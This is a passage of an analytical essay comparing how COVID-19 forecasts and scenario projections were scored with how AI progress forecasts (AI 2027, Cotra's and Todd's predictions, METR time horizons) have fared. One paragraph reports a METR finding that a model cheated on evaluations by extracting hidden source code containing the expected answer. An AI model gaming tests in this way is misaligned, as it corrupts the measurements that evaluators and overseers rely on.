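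The crowd's ranges were far too narrow. Its 90% ranges for cases contained 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. It won because its medians were good. The result also rests on very few people. Thirty-two took part, but usually only about six forecast in any week, and the only two who forecast every week co-wrote the study.

The researchers repeated the experiment in Britain in the summer of 2021, with small cash prizes and a public leaderboard. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) reports that 90 people took part, with a median of 17 a week. For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd's forecasts were 5% worse than those of the European hub's ensemble on the ordinary scale (a relative score of 1.05) but 9% better on the logarithmic scale (0.91). The ensemble had forecast lower numbers, which helped its score when cases suddenly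 peaked in July but hurt it during the rise before.

For deaths, the crowd scored 1.06 on the ordinary scale and 0.97 on the logarithmic one. With only 13 weeks of forecasts, differences this small could easily be chance. Even so, the later literature review in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* states that people beat the models on cases in both experiments, without mentioning the scale, which readers need to know when deciding whether to trust people or models.

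### What a hub for AI forecasts could copy

Most of the record-keeping would be easy to adopt for AI forecasts. Modellers could submit quantiles in a common format to a public archive that dates each submission, keeps old versions and accepts corrections under a stated rule. This would have prevented the confusion over the two median dates published for Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Each team could name its primary model in advance. An organiser could also state beforehand how poor a record would lead it to withdraw a forecast, as the CDC eventually withdrew its case forecasts.

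The scoring needs more adaptation. A baseline of no change is reasonable for deaths, which rise and fall, but almost any forecaster could beat it on time horizons, which have grown for years. A fairer baseline would continue the recent exponential trend, with ranges based on how far earlier models strayed from it. Scoring on a logarithmic scale matters even more here than it does for infections. METR's trend of doubling every seven months, extended from early 2025, missed GPT-5's horizon by about 0.6 hours and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 9. The second miss counts about 15 times as much as the first when measured in hours, but between four and five times as much when measured in doublings, where the misses are 0.4 and 2.0.

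Scoring a forecast with the WIS also requires knowing the outcome. Health departments revise death counts, but METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon was much less certain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Forecasts of 6 hours and 60 hours would both fit that estimate, though they are more than three doublings apart. A hub could average each forecast's score over the measurement's uncertainty, which would be fairer but would take longer to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

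The main feature of the COVID-19 hubs that AI forecasters cannot copy is the large number of outcomes. If a hub asked four times a year for forecasts of time horizons three, six, nine and twelve months ahead, each team would make 16 forecasts a year. A COVID-19 team covering every state made 200 a week. Suppose an AI forecaster's 90% ranges contain only 70% of outcomes. They would still have a 38% chance of containing at least eight of ten independent outcomes, which would look respectable. AI outcomes are also not independent, since one new training method can move every benchmark at once. COVID-19 outcomes in neighbouring states were related too, but the Hub had data from four separate waves.

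The hubs also benefited from short forecast horizons, which AI forecasters can only partly match. People forecasting COVID-19 deaths could see cases, which came before deaths. The best equivalent in AI is a company's unreleased models, which show what the public will be able to use some months later, but outsiders cannot see them. An AI company that joined a hub would have an advantage in forecasting the next release or two, but its good score would not be evidence that it could forecast further ahead.

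A good record of forecasting AI time horizons would come mostly from periods when the trend held. The COVID-19 models did well in such periods but failed when growth suddenly changed, and takeoff is by definition a change in growth. Within a few years, a hub could show which forecasting models predict the next year's horizons well. But the COVID-19 record suggests that even the best of them would give ranges that are too narrow for takeoff.

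## How AI forecasts have scored so far

Without a common hub, AI forecasters have mostly scored their own forecasts. The record consists of a few surveys, a tournament, one detailed scenario and some individual forecasts, nearly all about 2025 and 2026. Most forecasters underestimated progress in those years, and those who expected fast progress came closest.

### A survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, asked people to forecast eleven indicators for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents came mainly through posts on X and a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey therefore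 measures how well people who already expected rapid progress forecast the next year.

| Indicator | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
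| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The near-perfect median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath look slightly more accurate than they were. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered after that had already seen more than half of the year's gain. The RE-Bench outcome is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models that nobody tested might have done better. Outcomes also changed after scoring, as they did for COVID-19 deaths. The OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had written its analysis, which increased the median forecast's error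 from 6 points to 13.

Some respondents who underestimated Cybench scores thought that companies would avoid reporting high ones, since these might suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, many expected scores to quickly reach the practical ceiling of about 90%. Epoch AI found that, between them, the models it had tested solved 87% of the problems, but no single model came close to that.

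The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date and partly because revenue grew faster than respondents expected. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 number for OpenAI, and the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would give $21.8 billion from the correct starting point. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast. The survey's outdated starting figure accounts for a factor of 1.36, or about half the error, and the faster growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4.

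The forecast of public concern was too high. Respondents expected concern to rise more than fourfold, but a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

The other four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. OpenAI dropped one category, persuasion, so that question can't be scored. It raised the other three ratings. The median respondent had given these increases probabilities of 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for autonomy. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a probability and what happened, is (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²)/3, or 0.26. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to conclude that the respondents did worse than chance, but they show no skill either. The respondents mostly underestimated how much the models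 would help non-experts with biological weapons.

Forecasters who placed well also made the revenue error. Cotra came third of the 421 but forecast $17 billion. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reported overestimating nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

### Superforecasters, experts and executives

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting world events, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Four of its AI questions had answers by 2025. Three were about benchmark scores, and the fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result,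 the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's subjects. The institute found no clear link between participants' short-term accuracy and how much long-term risk they saw. Policymakers therefore can't settle the argument about catastrophic AI by comparing how well people forecast the last three years.

The institute now also runs a regular panel, LEAP, which collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own answers to the panel. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

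Todd's examples involve large errors. Most panel members expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In August 2025, Todd himself forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, eight months before Todd made his forecast. On this benchmark, they beat the institute's recruited panel by a wide margin, although they were a self-selected group of people enthusiastic or worried about AI.

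The worst miss was in mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

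Todd blames two mistakes for underestimating AI progress. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also read benchmark scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is more like a rise from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%. A panel in which many people made these mistakes would also underestimate progress, however large it was.

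Forecasters underestimated some developments, but most of them, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd judges that they were right.

He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that things they expected in six months arrived in six to eighteen. The record looks much worse on AI Forecast Ledger, a site that collects prominent predictions. By September 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled predictions, of which one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The four failures included the claims that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

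The two verdicts are compatible because they come from different sets of forecasts, and AI forecasters can look reckless or timid depending on which set is used. The site picks the most prominent claims, which get noticed because they are extreme. It also marks each one as a hit or a miss at its deadline, so an event that happens two months late counts the same as one that never happens. Todd mostly compared forecasts of numbers that rise steadily, where a forecast can be too high or too low and the size of the error is visible.

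### The AI 2027 scenario's pace of progress

AI 2027 contained dozens of dated statements about what AI companies would achieve, and its authors have graded them several times. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they introduced a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that the world is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For a level that both the scenario and the world have reached, it amounts to

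pace = months the scenario took ÷ months the world took

When the scenario appeared in April 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months. Dividing the forecast time by the actual time gives a pace of 2/6, or about 0.33. The scenario gives only the month, and counting to the end of June instead of the beginning raises the pace by half, to 3/6, or 0.5. Revenue came out slightly above 1, at about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario forecast a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model scored 74.5%, less than a fifth of the forecast gain.

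The headline estimate was that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but that figure depends on the averaging method. Sorting the predictions into categories such as compute and revenue, averaging within each, and then combining the categories gave 58% to 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, where growth was mostly on schedule, so a direct average gives compute nearly half the weight.

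An invented case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that all seven compute predictions have a pace of 1 and the other eight, spread evenly over four categories, have a pace of 0.55. The direct average is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.55)/15 = 0.76, while the average over the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.55)/5 = 0.64. The predictions are the same in both calculations, and only their weights differ. The authors preferred the second because they think the main uncertainty is what a given amount of compute can achieve, rather than how fast compute grows. That reason is sensible, and it led them to publish the less flattering figure.

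The faulty graph on the AI 2027 website, whose shrinking doublings were applied to the wrong quantity, makes an even larger difference. METR's measurements of the 80% time horizon rose at 0.66 times the pace of the graph's curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a run of the actual April 2025 model, chosen because it reached a superhuman coder in March 2027.

The COVID-19 hubs would have scored the published graph, since readers saw it and the authors could not have adjusted it afterwards. The 1.04 figure instead measures whether the model behind the scenario was a good one. But the authors picked that run out of many after the event, because it matched the scenario's date, and a modeller who can choose a run in hindsight can usually find one that fits. The authors reported both numbers, so readers can decide.

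An earlier outside assessment was more favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, estimated that progress was about one month behind the scenario after six months, or roughly 0.83 times the scenario's pace. It also found that essentially every prediction for August 2025, mostly about products, had come true by the end of September. The AI Futures Project likewise judged most of its qualitative statements to be on schedule, but its quantitative predictions were less accurate.

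A pace below 1 does not by itself show that the authors forecast badly. Todd points out that the scenario described the path they thought most likely, and that their median forecasts were later. If the scenario's remaining events happen at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff comes between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the authors estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. That range includes the dates Lifland gave for a superhuman coder when the scenario came out.

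### From behind schedule to ahead of it

In August 2026 the project raised its estimate of the pace from 65% to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase came from revenue. The scenario had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But the increase only partly reflects a change in the world, because the project also changed its list of predictions. It removed items that had expired, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had shown some of the slowest progress, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It kept a measure of public attention to AI, which had the largest error but is weak evidence of how fast the technology is improving.

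Over the same year, the project's dates for its main milestones moved several times.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

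The Superhuman AI Researcher is a later milestone than the Automated Coder, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. So the November dates are earlier than the April ones for something harder.

The April change came partly from new data and partly from judgment. After METR revised its task set and measured new models, the AI Futures Project shortened its estimates of the current doubling time, Kokotajlo's from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland's to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast about half a year earlier.

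The November change was more abrupt. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based it mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The team inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 (consistent with 2^0.8, or 1.74), and concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

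In the scenario, AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. Averaging that with the growth of computing power, which AI does not speed up, gives an overall speedup of about 1.45, well below 1.7. But the bottom of METR's range, treated the same way, gives 1.3^0.8, or 1.23, which would put the world behind the scenario.

The same quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research, had been one of the furthest behind schedule in the grading at the start of the year. That grading relied on METR's trial with open-source developers and a survey of Anthropic's staff. By November, the graders had an estimate from evaluators who had seen inside the company. Part of the jump from far behind to five months ahead may come from this change in how the quantity was measured.

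The result is also the clearest test of the AI Futures Model against an observation so far, and the model did badly. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the probability that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026 was below 4%. Either METR's estimate is too high, something the modellers thought very unlikely happened, or the model is wrong. Lifland and his co-authors assume the model is wrong and call their search for the cause highly preliminary.

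They still used the model again, discarding every simulated run that did not show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, three months after the post appeared. Filtering is a legitimate way to bring new evidence into a simulation, but it works best when a good share of the runs survive. Here fewer than one run in 25 passed, and those runs used extreme parameter values, so the forecast depended on a part of the model that its makers had barely considered. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later.

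Simpler methods gave later dates too. Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty in the inputs was handled. Extending Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. All of these use data from the same company over a short period, so their agreement to within about a year is weaker evidence than it seems.

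The November dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much, so they are strictly projections rather than forecasts. Anyone who wants to score the 2027 date would first have to show that no such slowdown took place.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra registered a forecast that can be scored more cleanly. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon METR would have reported by 31 December was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to bound, though probably about 40 hours in reality. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she added a few hours in case the recent faster growth continued.

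Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. She guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The best available outcome is a little more favourable to Cotra's first answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. That is 16 hours, or 0.7 doublings, above Cotra's median. With her range included, the weighted interval score is 8.7 hours, or 0.43 doublings on a logarithmic scale. A forecast of 20 hours with no range, about what the old trend implied, would have scored 20 hours and 1.0 doublings. Cotra's error was less than half the trend's on both scales,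 partly because she gave a range.

The score is provisional for two reasons. METR may report a newer model before the end of the month, and if horizons double every 3.6 months, a model released 3.6 months later would have a horizon of 80 hours. The current measurement may also be too high. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR estimated that correcting errors in the human task times could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with anything from zero to 60% possible. That estimate was for the older task set, and the longer tasks added in November should reduce the problem. The table shows how Cotra's two numbers would score in each case, taking her March guess as exactly 100 hours.

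| Longest horizon at the end of 2026 | Error of January median (24 hours) | Error of March guess (100 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours (40 hours less 30%) | 4 hours, 0.2 doublings | 72 hours, 1.8 doublings |
| 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | 16 hours, 0.7 doublings | 60 hours, 1.3 doublings |
| 55 hours | 31 hours, 1.2 doublings | 45 hours, 0.9 doublings |
| 80 hours (one doubling later) | 56 hours, 1.7 doublings | 20 hours, 0.3 doublings |

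The January median scores better in hours for any outcome below 62 hours, but in doublings only for outcomes below 49, so the two scales disagree about which forecast was better at 55 hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that each doubling of human time adds about the same difficulty once tasks take longer than half an hour, which gives some support for using doublings here. Few of the tasks in their data took longer than a working day, so applying their finding to horizons of 24 to 100 hours is an extrapolation.

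A forecast of "the longest reported horizon" also needs a rule, set before the year begins, for which METR figure counts. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours, with a range from 5 to 40, if such runs counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The longest reported horizon also depends on which models METR has time to measure. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the best models, and it has skipped some, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

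Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 follow the same pattern as those for 2025. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $110 billion in annualised revenue in December, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion, and the first two alone had passed $100 billion by July. She also listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of the year, and expected roughly one of these predictions to fail. The prediction that AI could not write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would publish did fail, since by Todd's account AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October.

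### One period and similar questions

Most of these forecasts were scored by the people who made them. There is little evidence for the usual worry that such graders flatter themselves. The AI Futures Project led with the lower of its two averages, Cotra wrote two posts about her own errors, and Todd called one of his forecasts woefully off. A less visible risk is that graders have to choose which version of a graph to score, which expired predictions to drop and how to group the rest. In the AI 2027 grading, each of these choices could change the result by more than the difference between two reasonable forecasters. Even honest graders face these choices, and an outside scorer who fixed the rules in advance would remove them.

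The questions are also alike. AI Digest chose its five benchmarks because they relate to AI research, and Epoch AI notes that scores on them tend to rise together. That reduces how much eleven questions can teach. If n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With eleven outcomes and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.8. With a correlation of 0.2 it is still only 3.7. The respondents' good year on benchmarks is closer to two or three successes than to eleven.

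Forecasters have done much worse at predicting how benchmark results relate to other kinds of work, which is what policymakers need to know. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The earlier forecast had been about 4 times, an error of more than two doublings. The paper also estimates that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies are 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's suite. Naam puts that gap at 33 times or more for 80% success, so the two estimates differ by at least a factor of ten.

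Finally, every forecast here covers roughly the same two years, when progress followed the faster trend that began in 2024. Anyone who leans towards fast progress looks skilled on every question in such a period. The COVID-19 models that did well in the summer of 2020 gave little guidance about the winter, and a ranking of AI forecasters from 2025 and 2026 could reverse just as quickly if data or spending on chips ran short.

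The AI Digest survey offers a small test of whether ranking forecasters by their short-term accuracy shows whose long-term forecasts to trust. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 had forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. Over the year the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected them later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree closely on next year's scores and still differ by decades about when AI will replace researchers, because one of them thinks the scores are weak evidence about that. If their score forecasts prove accurate for a year, that gives no reason to prefer either person's date.

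## Evaluating what-if projections

Forecasts are scored against what happened, so a projection cannot be scored this way if its conditions never hold. In a 2023 witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Neil Ferguson pointed out that governments rarely if ever adopt a modelled policy exactly. In his view, modellers can use their record on past forecasts, but not on past scenarios, to choose between models.

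Governments still need projections because epidemic forecasts lose their value after a few weeks. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* explains that new restrictions and variants can change the course of an epidemic. Scenario modellers assume these changes, which forecasters would have to predict. This lets them look further ahead but makes their results harder to check.

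### The half-million figure

People often cite Report 9 as a failed forecast. According to *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020), a summary from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, Ferguson's team estimated that an epidemic without control measures would infect 81% of people in Great Britain and kill about 510,000. By 2023, about 227,000 people in the UK had died of COVID-19, so the estimate looks too high by a factor of more than two.

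The estimate applied only in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behavior". Healthcare Purchasing News quoted this condition in its article but left it out of the headline, *COVID-19 predicted to infect 81% of US population*. Neither part of the condition held, since the government imposed a lockdown a week after the report appeared and people had started to stay at home before the lockdown.

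Some parts of the projection can still be checked. It had 81% of about 65 million people infected and 510,000 dead, which implies that the disease kills about 1% of those infected. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimated that rate in England at 1.0% at the start of the first wave, with a range of 0.85% to 1.21%. It also estimated R0 at 2.8, compared with the 2.4 used in the projection. In a second statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ferguson estimated that infections had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, which was within the range Report 9 explored. All of these later estimates come from Imperial, but the Edinburgh rerun also pointed to a higher R0. On this evidence, the projection of 510,000 deaths was not exaggerated for the situation it described.

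In late March 2020, with the lockdown in force, Ferguson also said that UK COVID-19 deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. This did not conflict with his first projection, which assumed a different policy, although Truth or Fiction (2020) documented that people took it as an admission that the first had been wrong. The policy behind the second projection stayed in place, at least through the first wave, so that projection should be scored against actual deaths. Knock and colleagues estimate that about 48,600 people died in England alone by 1 July, so the projection was far too low.

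### When publication changes the outcome

Report 9 also helped make its own condition false by influencing policy. Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course* (2020) credited it with a quick change of strategy in both Britain and the United States. According to The Independent's *Coronavirus*, aides to Boris Johnson, then prime minister, said it was largely responsible for his change of mind. A warning that changes policy in this way will look wrong afterwards to anyone who forgets that it was conditional.

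Forecasts that give no condition have a worse problem, because the forecaster has to allow for the reaction to the forecast. Suppose 500,000 people would die if nobody reacted, and every 10,000 deaths in a published forecast frighten people into precautions that save 8,000. If the forecaster publishes the number D, the outcome is

deaths = 500,000 − 0.8 · D

Suppose a model projects 500,000 deaths if nobody reacts, and the public response prevents 0.8 deaths for each death in the published forecast. Publishing 500,000 then leads to 100,000 deaths, and the forecast looks five times too high. The only forecast that would come true is 500,000/1.8, or about 278,000. A forecaster who cares about accuracy scores has a reason to publish that number, although publishing 500,000 would save about 178,000 more lives. Stating the projection with its condition ("500,000 deaths if nobody reacts") avoids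 the conflict.

In practice nobody knows the 0.8, and for AI even the direction of the reaction is uncertain. Investors could respond to a forecast that AI will soon automate research by buying more chips, which would bring the date forward, or governments could respond by restricting development, which would push it back.

### Four scenarios at a time

The best attempt to check projections systematically came from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which opened in December 2020 as a longer-range counterpart to the Forecast Hub. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) describes the hub's method and judges its results.

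For each round of projections, the organisers worked with health officials to choose two uncertain factors and set two levels for each, usually low and high, which gave four scenarios. One round combined two levels of vaccine uptake with two assumptions about how easily a new variant spread. An official could then compare high and low uptake under each assumption. If extra vaccination prevented many deaths in both comparisons, the case for it did not depend on knowing how easily the variant spread.

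Between four and nine teams took part in each round. Every team ran its own model on all four scenarios and submitted 23 quantiles for weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths over the next 12 to 52 weeks. The Hub ran 16 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022 and published 14 of them. It cancelled one because Omicron made the scenarios obsolete before their release.

### Scoring the scenario before the model

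Howerton and colleagues separated errors in the assumptions from errors in the models, as Hausfather's team had done for climate projections. They began by comparing the assumptions with what happened.

The 14 published rounds had 28 uncertain factors in all. Only 19 could be compared with later data, and for 14 of these the real value fell between the low and high assumptions. For most of the other nine, no data existed. Early scenarios, for instance, specified how far people would comply with restrictions, but Howerton's team found no source that measured compliance in enough detail.

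New variants disrupted the projections most. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not included became dominant, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. The evaluators excluded all weeks after an unexpected variant accounted for more than half of infections, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. They also lost some weeks because official data collection ended in March 2023.

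For the remaining 292 weeks, they scored only the scenario closest to reality, or two scenarios when the data did not show which was closer. The scored combinations made up 31% of all scenario-week combinations. The table shows the results for the Hub's combined projection. Lower scores are better in the last two rows.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 95% range, combined projection | 79% | 80% | 78% |
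| Outcomes inside the 95% range, typical single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Weighted interval score relative to a no-change baseline | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Weighted interval score relative to the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The combined projection was clearly more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, but that assumption is easy to beat over several months. The projection's 95% ranges missed about one outcome in five, when they should have missed one in twenty. It was less accurate than the four-week forecasts, which used more recent data for most weeks. But the projections also had an advantage, because the evaluators picked the best-matching scenario with hindsight, while the forecasters had only one attempt.

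The Hub was poor at anticipating changes in direction. Its median projection correctly identified whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. When numbers were rising, it showed a rise only 24% of the time.

Two results show why the assumptions and the models need to be evaluated separately. In the rounds before the Delta wave, the scenarios bracketed how easily Delta spread, yet the projections missed the wave's size and timing and scored worse than in any other period. The error came from the models, possibly because vaccine protection faded faster than they assumed. The second result is that the scenario closest to reality scored best in 24 of 42 comparisons, when it should always have done so if the method worked perfectly. In the others, a projection that used less accurate assumptions, or that continued after an unexpected variant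 arrived, scored better, so its errors must have cancelled out.

Howerton's team also acknowledges a larger gap. When officials used the Hub to decide who should get booster vaccines, they needed the difference between its projections with and without wide booster use. Only one of those futures took place, and a good score for that projection is little evidence that the model was right about the other, or therefore about the benefit of boosters.

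### The 23,000 deaths

The same gap affects claims about the past. In November 2025 the Inquiry published its findings on the government's decisions. It stated in the executive summary that "modelling has established" that England would have had 48% fewer deaths in the first wave, or about 23,000 fewer, if it had locked down on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than it did.

The number comes from Knock and colleagues, a team at Imperial that included Ferguson. They built a model of England's seven health service regions and fitted it to data on deaths, hospital patients, tests and antibody surveys. When they reran it with the lockdown one week earlier, estimated deaths up to 1 July fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400). If the model is right, an earlier lockdown would have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives. A lockdown one week later would have raised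 deaths to 132,800.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a simpler method, extrapolating the growth of confirmed cases, and estimated a higher figure of about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June if measures had started a week earlier. Both studies assume that infections were growing fast until the government acted, so their agreement that earlier measures would have saved many lives is not independent evidence for that assumption.

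In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain, wrote to the Inquiry. In his letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, he objected that "established" overstated the certainty of the result. He added that, as Ferguson had confirmed, the modellers had brought forward by a week both the lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March, such as advice to avoid unnecessary contact. The Inquiry's sentence mentioned only the lockdown.

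The second objection matters more. Suppose infections doubled every four days before 16 March and every seven days in the week of voluntary measures. Introducing both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier removes a week of unrestrained growth and cuts the number of infections at the start of lockdown by 70%. Replacing the voluntary week with a lockdown removes a week of slower growth and cuts that number by 50%. If voluntary measures had already stopped the growth, replacing them with a lockdown would have prevented only that week's infections, while introducing both steps a week earlier would still have cut infections by 70%.

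That also clarifies part of the dispute over whether lockdowns worked. In UnHerd (2025), the economist David Paton called the 48% figure "simply not credible", citing work by the statistician Simon Wood suggesting that infections in England were falling before the lockdown began. If Wood is right, the Inquiry's sentence is badly wrong, but the modelled result could still hold, provided people would have responded to earlier advice as they did to the real advice. The voluntary measures would then explain most of the effect.

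Paton's other evidence is less direct. He cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by about 3% on average, and a study that found no lower excess deaths in countries that acted earlier. Such comparisons are weak evidence about one week in England, because governments chose when to act partly according to how bad their outbreaks looked. His example of Sweden is better, because Sweden had no lockdown and so came closer to meeting the condition of a no-lockdown projection. But Sweden also took voluntary measures, so its outcome does not show what doing nothing would have caused.

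Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the wording was "too definitive". He noted that the main report had used "estimated" and "could have", and said the finding about timing rested on all the evidence rather than on one model. The Inquiry introduced stricter checks on statistics in its summaries. Connah maintained that the point about voluntary measures did not change the position, but it does change what the 23,000 figure measures. A reader who wants to know when to order a lockdown needs a different calculation.

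The estimate also stops on 1 July 2020, a limit that all sides could accept. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* noted that the Inquiry did not suggest that the pandemic's total death toll would have been lower.

### Dates that assume full speed

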